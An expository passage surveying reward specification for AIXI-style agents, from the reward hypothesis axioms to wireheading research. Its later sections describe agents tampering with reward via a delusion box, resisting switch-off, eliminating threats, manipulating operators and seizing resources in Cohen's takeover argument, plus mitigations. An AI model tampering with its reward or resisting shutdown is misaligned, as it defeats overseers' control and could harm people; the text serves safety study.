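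If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1/2 and 1, the lowest is 1/2, so always taking the risk is worth 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe. Adding a constant to every possible reward no longer changes the agent's preferences, because the worst case moves by the same amount. But those preferences now depend on the lowest reward the designers list as possible. If they list 0, even though the environment never gives it, the value of the risky policy falls back to 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst.

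### When one number per step is enough

Even with a well-chosen range, designers may have goals that no reward can express. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that no such goals exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

They describe a goal as preferences between gambles, where each gamble assigns probabilities to finite histories. One gamble might be a 90% chance of a clean flat and a 10% chance of a clean flat with a broken vase. They then state five axioms.

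| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the designers prefer one or are indifferent | Justice and mercy, if nobody can rank them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | A limit on average energy use |
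| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A life that no number of clean tiles can outweigh |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step | Using a different tool in each room |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility. Preferences that satisfy them have a utility function $u$, and the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward then follows immediately. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility it brings:

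$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

Suppose the utility of a robot's history starts at 0 and is 0.3 after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.9 after three. The reward at each step is the change in utility, so the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. The same calculation works for any history, so the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. This kind of reward also suits universal agents, because it requires no assumptions about the present state.

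However, the rewards it gives designers need not lie between 0 and 1. The preferences determine the rewards up to a positive factor, so designers can multiply them all by ten but can't add a constant. In the example, the second step has a reward of −0.1 because the designers would rather the robot had stopped after the first. Raising every reward by 0.1 would remove the negative reward, but it would also give the robot an extra 0.1 for every step, so the robot would sometimes prefer a longer history to a better one. Adding a constant does no harm if every history has the same length. Otherwise the designers need negative rewards or an explicit value for stopping.

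The fifth axiom is necessary if the reward may depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists exactly when preferences satisfy all five axioms, though the discount factor may have to vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an extra additivity condition, and that otherwise the agent needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

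### Goals that depend on more than the current state

A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, is standard in reinforcement learning. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could give a learning agent with such a reward. The designer can always get the agent to follow one particular policy by giving a reward of 1 when its action matches the policy and 0 when it doesn't. But the designer then has to know the right action in every state, which the reward channel was supposed to make unnecessary. Abel and colleagues therefore let the designer name several acceptable policies, or rank policies or courses of events. For each kind of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

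One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. For example, a robot might move back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and its owner might want it to scrub one and vacuum the other, without minding which. If scrubbing and vacuuming earn $a$ and $b$ in the kitchen, and $c$ and $d$ in the hall, then the two acceptable policies earn $a+d$ and $b+c$ per round, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a+c$ and $b+d$. Both pairs add up to $a+b+c+d$, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting changes the weight of each room, but the same argument applies.

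Sometimes a Markov reward can capture a task if acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable ones and need not be equally good. Suppose the owner objects only to vacuuming in both rooms. No Markov reward can make the other three policies exactly equal and still better than that one. But if the robot earns 1 for scrubbing and 0 for vacuuming, the three acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1 per round, and the bad one earns 0. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task or show that none exists.

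A reward that can depend on the past solves the original problem. The owner gives a reward of 1 in the hall if the robot uses a different tool from the one it used in the kitchen. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many ways of specifying goals and includes a similar two-state environment with a ranking of four policies that no Markov reward can produce. A reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward, can produce it. Another solution is to use several numbers as the reward. For example, one number could count scrubbing and another vacuuming, with each required to reach at least 1 per round. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some combination of numbers can pick out any given set of deterministic policies.

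AIXI can handle the two tools because its environment can send a reward that depends on the whole history, and AIXI remembers the whole history. For real machines, learning and memory become the problem. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that an agent could hardly learn a reward for each. The person or program that sends the reward may also need to remember everything that has happened.

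In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, letting rewards depend on the robot's history does not help. The robot starts in the kitchen, and its owner wants a policy that keeps it there. The owner also cares what the robot would do in the hall, which it never enters under that policy. Two such policies that differ only in what the robot would do in the hall produce identical histories, so they earn identical rewards however the owner assigns rewards.

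Bowling and colleagues reply that this is not a preference about outcomes. They assume from the start that preferences between policies depend only on the resulting histories. That is a reasonable way to define a goal, but it leaves out things designers often care about, such as whether a robot would stop if someone shouted. Designers would have to stage the situation to teach this through rewards, as with the smell of smoke.

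### Goals that break the other axioms

A reward that depends on the whole history still requires the first four axioms, and some fairly ordinary goals break them. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants it to carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its average energy use within an hourly budget. Driving slowly carries one passenger an hour and uses exactly the budget. Driving fast carries three but uses one unit too many, so the owner prefers driving slowly. Parking carries nobody and uses two units less than the budget. If the taxi parks half the time, it stays within the budget at either speed, so the owner prefers driving fast, which carries an average of 1.5 passengers an hour instead of 0.5. Adding the same parking time to both options has reversed the owner's preference, which violates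 the independence axiom.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that a constrained goal like this doesn't always fit their definition of a goal. They're right, but budgets are so common that this counts against the hypothesis as a claim about everything people mean by goals. The owner could instead have the taxi maximise the number of passengers minus a fixed penalty for each unit of energy used. This will often work well enough, though in general no single penalty has the same effect as a budget.

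Completeness raises a different problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward can't express goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. One reply is that a robot has to do something, so its designers may as well rank the options, but having to choose doesn't show that the options are comparable. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music usually still can't choose if the legal salary goes up by a pound, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then choose law. A reward can't represent the first person's indecision, because it treats every undecided case as either a tie or a definite preference.

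People also violate the axioms by mistake, as many psychology experiments have shown. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. This protects the hypothesis but doesn't help designers much, because the preferences designers report when choosing rewards are also human behaviour.

In *The Archimedean Trap* (2020), the mathematician Samuel Alexander objected to using real numbers as rewards at all. Any positive real number, however small, exceeds any other if you add it to itself enough times. So if a clean tile is worth anything, enough clean tiles are worth more than a human life. Alexander argued that a generally intelligent machine should be able to handle tasks in which no amount of one good makes up for another, and that real-valued rewards therefore can't be enough. Such tasks violate the continuity axiom.

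Designers can get around this if the number of tiles is limited. In a building with a thousand tiles, they can make a life worth 1,001 tiles, and no amount of cleaning will outweigh it. The robot would still accept a one-in-2,000 chance of someone dying in order to clean a single tile. Raising the value of a life lowers the risk the robot will accept, but no finite value brings that risk to zero. People accept very small risks to life for trivial benefits whenever they drive to buy milk, so a high finite value may be closer to what designers want than an absolute rule.

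When designers do want an absolute rule, Alexander suggested using richer number systems, with quantities too small for any number of them to add up to 1. The mathematician Melvin Hausner had already extended expected utility to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity. A cleaning robot could then receive two numbers, one for lives and one for tiles, and consider tiles only when two actions are exactly equally safe. Such ties would almost never occur for a universal agent, because AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including many strange ones in which scrubbing a particular tile slightly changes someone's chance of survival. The two actions would nearly always differ in expected lives, perhaps in the hundredth decimal place, and the robot would choose on that basis without considering the tiles.

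## An agent that can alter its own input

Even a reward that ranked every outcome exactly as the designers do would have to reach the agent through a sensor, a cable and a few cells of memory, and the agent might learn to change any of these. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines connected by tapes, and only the environment writes on the percept tape. But the agent's actions influence what the environment writes, and AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment in which certain actions replace the intended reward with a 1.

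### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and it runs a program that the agent chooses.

Each action therefore has two parts, $a_t=(d_t,a'_t)$. The second part, $a'_t$, acts on the agent's ordinary surroundings, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The first part, $d_t$, is the program for the box. The inner environment sends out a percept $e'_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

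$$e_t=d_t(e'_t)$$

At first the program copies its input, so the box makes no difference. A cleaning robot could leave it that way and earn its reward by cleaning. It could instead send the box a program that passes on the camera image unchanged and sets the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment has no access to the program.

Real robots have no such box, but Ring and Orseau use it to represent any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out the reward. They think an intelligent agent is likely to find one because it will have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors.

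### How likely the box has to be

A reward-seeking agent would use the box if it were certain the box existed. If it isn't certain, it has to compare two gambles. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 at every step if the box exists, and at least 0 if it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least $P$ per step. If the agent ignores the box, it expects $\bar r$ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't, so ignoring the box is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. Trying is certainly better when

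$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work will use the box once it assigns it a probability above 2/3. The threshold is about 0.91 if honest work brings 0.9, and 1/2 if it brings nothing.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may try the box well before the condition is met. The calculation assumes that if there is no box, an agent that tries to use one gets nothing from then on, while an agent that works honestly gets a perfect reward. A failed attempt would often lose far less reward. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left, expects a reward of 0.5 at each, and loses one step's reward if it tries the box and finds nothing. Trying then has an expected reward of $100P+49.5(1-P)$, compared with 50 for carrying on as before, so trying is better once $P$ exceeds about 1%.

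Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to get that high. AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee that much exploration, since AIXI may never try an action from which it expects little reward. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

### Four agents with the same box

The agent's whole goal is a number that the box can overwrite, so the reward may seem to be at fault. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that choose actions by the same formula and differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

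| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward | Sets the reward to 1 and passes on the rest |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Produces inputs that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it rules out about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

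The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its designers give it a rule that scores its observations 1 if they satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Suppose the goal is to see three clean rooms in a row, and honest cleaning takes ten steps. Cleaning is then worth $2^{-10}$. The box could show the robot three pictures of clean rooms in three steps, which is worth $2^{-3}$ if the box exists. The robot will use the box if it assigns a probability above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%, to the box existing. The threshold is lower for harder goals, because honest work takes longer but showing the pictures does not.

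Removing the reward from the percept is therefore not enough to solve the problem. The goal-seeking agent's rule scores what the agent sees, which the box controls. Some proposals replace the reward with a utility function that scores the state of the world itself, which might avoid this problem.

The prediction-seeking agent has even less reason to look at the world. A flat with people in it is hard to predict, so the agent uses the box to show itself something easy to predict, such as a grey picture that never changes.

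The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, counting each by its weight. Suppose it has eight equally likely hypotheses about three closed cupboards, each of which may be full or empty. Opening one cupboard leaves four hypotheses, and opening all three leaves one. The agent gains nothing by faking its input. If it programs the box to show it three full cupboards, it already knows what it will see, so all eight hypotheses remain.

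Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. They expect that a version that has to learn about its environment would behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent isn't much help to designers who want a particular task done. It does not deceive itself, but if they want clean floors, they have no channel for giving it an interest in them. It might take the vacuum cleaner apart to see how it works. Its measure of knowledge also treats important and trivial facts alike. Each toss of a fair coin rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, so by this measure the agent could learn a great deal from watching coin tosses.

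### Why the reward-seeker guards its own code

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see what is happening around them while they use the box. The reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward, so it still receives its camera image. Its observation can also include the reward it would have received without the box. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour with human drug use, except that this agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

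Once the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, it can gain more only by making this last for more steps. To study this, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's code. They defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then considered a simple case in which a reward-seeking agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.

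In this case, a reward-seeking agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like the survival agent. While its code is intact, it sets its reward to 1. If the environment replaces its code with the simpleton, the simpleton sets the reward to 0. The two agents therefore get the same utility at every step and choose actions for the same reasons. Ring and Orseau argue that real reward-seeking agents with access to such a box could behave like this "under reasonable circumstances", though the argument covers only the case with two possible programs.

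Suppose such an agent has 1,000 steps left, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off after 500. Removing that risk adds $0.01\times500=5$ units to its expected reward. Mopping the kitchen adds nothing, unless a dirty kitchen makes the owner more likely to switch it off. An agent with positive rewards already had a reason to avoid an early end, but with the box this is its only reason to do anything.

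The goal of survival can also make an agent stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After a while the agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

A goal-seeking agent that can lose its code has a harder choice, because using the box would keep it from seeing danger coming. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to make itself safe first, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. But survival isn't enough for its goal, which also requires it to keep finding things it did not expect.

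### The blue tile experiments

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) studied which parts of its input an agent has reason to alter, and ran simulations to see whether it would. An agent wireheads when it corrupts its own internal workings to get the maximum reward without achieving its designers' goal. The name comes from experiments like those of James Olds and Peter Milner, who put electrodes into rats' brains in 1954 to stimulate "reward" directly.

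Majha and colleagues drew diagrams with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it influences. An agent has reason to interfere with anything that influences its reward. In the standard model of AIXI, the environment supplies the reward directly, so no arrow runs from the observation to the reward and the agent gains nothing by faking what it sees. If a program calculates the reward from the observation, that arrow exists, and a robot that loses reward for every patch of dirt in its camera image can then gain by covering the lens. This explains why Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent leaves its camera image alone while their goal-seeking agent replaces it.

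The agent can also interfere with the rule that produces a reward or an observation. For rewards, this rule is the reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number. Designers often train this program on human feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent could then corrupt the reward function by influencing the feedback as well as by rewriting the code.

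Majha and colleagues ran their experiments in AIXIjs, a program that runs a scaled-down AIXI in small simulated worlds. The worlds were square grids with sides of 7 to 20 tiles. The agent received a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall. When it stepped onto a dispenser, it received a high reward with a fixed probability. It knew the map from the start except for the dispenser's position.

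Each world also had a blue tile that altered the agent's input after the agent stepped on it. Majha and colleagues tried four versions of this tile. One replaced the reward with the largest number available, and another changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum. A third replaced the agent's percepts so that it always appeared to be surrounded by dispensers, and the fourth changed the observation function so that every tile appeared to contain a dispenser.

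They report that the agent used the blue tile in all four versions. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but an agent that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. They give no success rates, so it's hard to tell how far ahead an agent had to plan.

The agent knew where the blue tile was, so it didn't have to discover the shortcut by exploring. In the version that replaced the reward, the new reward was about $10^{16}$, far more than the agent could earn otherwise. If rewards had been limited to the range 0 to 1, the tile could at most have doubled the reward of an agent already earning 0.5 per step. The experiments are good evidence that a planner will take a shortcut it knows about, but weaker evidence that it would find one on its own.

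Majha and colleagues count any action on the agent's own reward, observations or beliefs as wireheading. They acknowledge that this definition may include some desirable behaviour, such as improving how the agent collects data. For example, a robot changes its observations both when it wipes dust off its camera lens and when it tapes a photograph over the lens. The owner can tell the two apart by knowing what the camera is for, which the robot has to work out.

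### What was the reward about?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't work out from its rewards what satisfied the people who sent them. Suppose people send a high reward because something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to determine what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation can refute this conclusion.

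Cohen explained the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an example highly favorable to the designers. They have a magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, that displays a number from 0 to 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

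The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit every reward so far, but they lead to different actions. An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

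The agent can also use the paper to test the models. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 1 and the agent receives 1, the distal model is wrong. This would happen in the arrangement Cohen describes, because the reward comes through the camera.

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would come to believe in their delusion box. Cohen and colleagues explain how an agent could form that belief. It needs a model of where its reward comes from to do its job well, and once it has two models that lead to different actions, it has a reason to find out which is right.

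Whether the test is worth its cost depends on the numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects from honest work, and $n$ the number of steps left after the test. Suppose the test costs one step's reward, and that if the proximal model is right, the agent can get 1 at every later step. The test then pays when

$$p\,(1-\bar r)\,n>\bar r$$

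With $p=0.1$ and $\bar r=0.6$, the agent needs more than 15 steps. If $p$ is one in a billion, it needs more than 1.5 billion, or about 48 years at one step a second.

Designers might try to lower $p$ by holding up pieces of paper during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model can be adapted to "The reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button," which fits the new evidence as well as the distal model does. But this version is more complicated and therefore less probable. With AIXI's weights, thirty extra bits would make it about a billion times less probable. Cohen thought it was worth investigating whether designers could add enough complexity in this way.

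### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues went much further in an article for The Decoder, writing that humanity would probably not survive if people deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument rests on six assumptions. These assumptions concern agents that choose actions for the reward they predict, which trained systems need not do.

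| | Assumption | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | A narrow system that never has to work out its task |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that its designers have made pessimistic |
| 3 | It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model | A chess program |
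| 4 | Testing the models costs it little | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5 | Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent shut in with its operator |
| 6 | It can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent hardly more capable than people |

The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the models and then to value control over what the camera sees. The third is especially important, because the first two would not make an agent test a model it considered absurd. Cohen defends the third assumption for agents that work in the real world. Such agents need detailed models of computers and cameras anyway, so describing the reward as the number the camera sees adds little complexity.

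The last two assumptions explain how a robot with a piece of paper could lead to catastrophe. Cohen thinks a capable agent that planned for the long term would make sure nobody could interfere before it held up the paper, since people would otherwise notice and switch it off. Even then, it could always reduce the remaining risk a little further. If more resources would raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it would have a reason to take them, even though people need some of the same resources to grow food.

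This is close to Ring and Orseau's survival agent, but the definition of AIXI implies neither of the last two assumptions. Whether an agent could gain lasting control depends on what it can physically do and how well people can watch it. Someone could accept the first four assumptions and expect agents to tamper with their rewards when they can, without expecting any of them to take over the world.

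Cohen doesn't expect using other AI systems as guards to solve the problem. If the guards also maximise reward, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### How designers could break the argument

Cohen thinks the argument fails for a chess program because the third assumption doesn't hold. The model "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a program that records the result. The chess program would also have trouble testing the second model, since it can only move pieces.

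An agent with a short horizon would lose more reward by running the test than it could gain. With the figures used above, the agent needs more than 15 steps to make up the loss, so an agent that maximises only its next five rewards won't run the test. Cohen is fairly comfortable with an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour, but worries that if the agent relies on a clock to know when the hour is over, it might gain more time by breaking the clock. Designers would then have to consider how long it takes to break a clock, which is probably much less time than it takes to take over the world.

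Another option is to seal the agent in a room with the operator who gives the rewards. The agent can only display text to the operator, and it counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might still flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for what happens outside afterwards. The drawback is that the agent can help the rest of the world only through what the operator understands and remembers.

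Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that breaks the second assumption. It keeps a set of models that fit its experience reasonably well, and judges each action by the model that predicts the worst result. For something as new as covering the camera, at least one model is likely to predict a disaster, so the agent leaves the camera alone. If every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it, and over time it learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor does. The agent has to consider enough models, because otherwise none of them might predict the disaster.

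Cohen would prefer designers to train agents to imitate people instead of maximising reward. He argues that an accurate imitator wouldn't take over the world, because no human has ever done so. But it also wouldn't do much better than the people it imitates. Quantilization is a compromise in which the agent imitates only the best of what a person might do, for instance the best tenth.

Quantilization turns back into maximisation if designers push it too far. An imitator can't be certain what a person would do, so it might assign a one-in-a-million probability to actions that no person would take. If designers then ask for the best one-in-a-trillion behaviour, the agent can take those actions, and it will choose whichever brings the most reward.

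Inverse reinforcement learning also gives the agent no reward. The agent watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and helps them achieve it. Cohen finds the same ambiguity here. If a robot receives recordings of someone tidying a flat, it may infer that the person wanted a tidy flat. But the person's actions also put recordings of human behaviour into the robot's memory, and the robot could infer that this was the purpose. It would then have a reason to take control of the recordings. Cohen allows that an agent may find this second reading less plausible from the start than the proximal model of reward.

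## Agents given a utility function in place of a reward

An agent that receives its reward as an input has a reason to take control of that input. Designers can instead replace the reward with a utility function, a rule the agent uses to score what happens, so that its percepts contain only observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent worked this way and still preferred the delusion box, because its utility function scored observations and the box could supply the ones it scored highly. Other proposals differ mainly in what the utility function scores and how designers get it into the agent.

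### Scoring whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a function $U$ that gives one number to each complete history of actions and observations. At step $k$ the agent takes the action

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}U(h)\,P(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $h$ is a history that runs to the last step, and $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to it, given the past, the action $a_k$ and the agent's own later choices. If $U$ adds up the rewards recorded in $h$, the agent is AIXI again. But $U$ can be any other function of $h$, such as the number of days on which the camera showed a clean floor.

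Because the record includes the agent's actions, $U$ can give different scores to identical pictures. A picture of a clean floor might score 1 if the robot has just mopped and 0 if it has just taped a photograph over the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case, in which a fixed policy reliably does the task and the function gives utility only while the agent follows that policy. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying its inputs. In one small grid world, such a function would give utility for one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping.

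Designers who can write that function could program the policy directly. If they write something looser, they have to anticipate the tricks. They may remember to penalise the photograph and forget that a robot can also hide dirt by switching off the light. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that AIXI can optimise only its input, and not parts of the world it can't observe. The objection applies to any utility function that depends only on observations.

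### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Dewey also described an agent whose designers don't have to settle on one function. They give it a pool of candidates and a rule, $P(U\mid h)$, for how probable each candidate is after a given history:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)\sum_{U}U(h)\,P(U\mid h)$$

The probability of each candidate utility function depends on the complete history, so the agent judges every possible future by what it would then believe about its goal. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone behaves sensibly only if it evaluates an action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

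Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its owner wants the shelves dusted and a 0.4 chance that she wants them left alone. Doing what she wants has a utility of 1, and doing the opposite has a utility of 0. If the robot starts dusting at once, its expected utility is 0.6. If it asks first and does as she says, its expected utility is 1, so it asks. An agent that scored every future by its present beliefs would value asking and obeying at only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. That is less than the 0.6 it expects from dusting, so it would have no reason to ask and would dust whatever she said.

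The difficulty is in specifying $P(U\mid h)$. Suppose dusting is awkward, and a good job has a utility of only 0.8. Asking and obeying is now worth $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times1=0.88$. But the robot knows that if it asks at three in the morning, the owner will mumble "leave it". If $P(U\mid h)$ gives probability 1 to whatever goal the owner states, asking at that hour is worth 1, because the robot becomes certain of a goal it can satisfy by doing nothing. If the answer leaves $P(U\mid h)$ unchanged, leaving the shelves alone is worth only 0.4, and the robot does better to wait until breakfast to ask.

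One defence of Dewey's agent is that it can't rewrite $P(U\mid h)$, which is part of its definition, but it can still influence the probabilities it assigns to utility functions by choosing which history to bring about. A commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions*, also on LessWrong, predicted that an agent able to influence its future utility functions would steer towards "big, easy" ones. Designers therefore have to specify what counts as evidence about the goal, and whether that includes evidence the agent arranged for itself.

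Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied how to stop an agent from manipulating the process that selects its values. He found a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but added that nobody yet knew of general agents with these features. His principle, the conservation of expected ethics, requires an agent's expected belief after an action to equal its current belief. Asking at breakfast meets this requirement, because the robot's belief in dusting will go to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to its current belief of 0.6. Asking at night fails, because the robot knows beforehand that the belief will drop to 0.

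An agent with a single consistent set of beliefs would satisfy this principle automatically. The robot violates the principle because it uses one rule to predict the owner's answer and a different rule to interpret that answer.

### Scoring the world through a learned model

A designer who wants a clean floor would like to score the floor itself rather than the camera's record of it. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) show how to turn this preference into a score for histories by averaging the utility of the world states that could have produced each history. If the agent tapes a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, the resulting history scores badly because the real floor is probably dirty. However, the average depends on how the real environment works, which neither the designers nor the agent knows.

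Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proposed that the agent work out an average of this kind from a model it learns. The agent first picks the program that best explains its history so far:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

$P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the history, and $\rho(q)$ favours short programs. The winning program, $q_0$, has internal variables that stand for things the agent can't see. Let $z$ be one course those variables may have taken. The utility of the history is then

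$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

A robot's designers might assign a utility of 1 to a clean kitchen floor and 0 to a dirty one. If the robot's model gives a 90% probability that the floor is clean, the expected utility is 0.9. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens doesn't raise it, because a good model accounts for the camera showing the photograph instead of the floor.

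In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then is set at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch. It can predict the position on three steps out of four and guesses right half the time on the other, for an average of $(3+\frac12)/4=0.875$. It could also overwrite its own observation, but then it would lose track of the switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the observation alone.

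In the other example, the agent has to match a variable it never sees. Three variables, two of which the agent observes, cycle through seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a break in the cycle at each step. The agent again does not fake its observations, because doing so would hide the breaks.

Both examples give the agent utility for guessing correctly, so information is valuable by construction. Hibbard suggests this is true more generally, because such an agent must make its estimates of the world more accurate to raise its utility. This doesn't hold for every goal. A robot that is 70% sure the floor is clean has a utility of 0.7. If it looks, its utility will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, which still averages 0.7. Looking helps only because the robot can then clean what is dirty. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate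 model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent may stop looking, but it still has nothing to gain from fooling itself, which is the more important half of his claim.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard's solution is to give the agent a specification, such as a description, a photograph or a recording, which it later matches to a structure in its model. For example, if the utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent has to find the variables that represent John Smith, and then those that represent his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning.

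The method therefore can't work when the designers know nothing about the environment. Hibbard replies that reward has the same limitation, because anyone who relies on a reward signal already makes a substantial assumption about the environment, namely that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do. This is the accuracy claim, and he is right that a designer who makes it is no longer ignorant of the environment.

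In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but says an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures first. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. Such errors tend to become obvious quickly, but an agent that has matched "John Smith" to a recorded voice on Smith's telephone could look after the recording for years without anything going wrong from its point of view.

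### Reward as evidence

Most designers can't specify everything they want, which is why Hutter wanted a reward channel. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the channel, but its agent treats each reward as evidence about a hidden utility function and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward.

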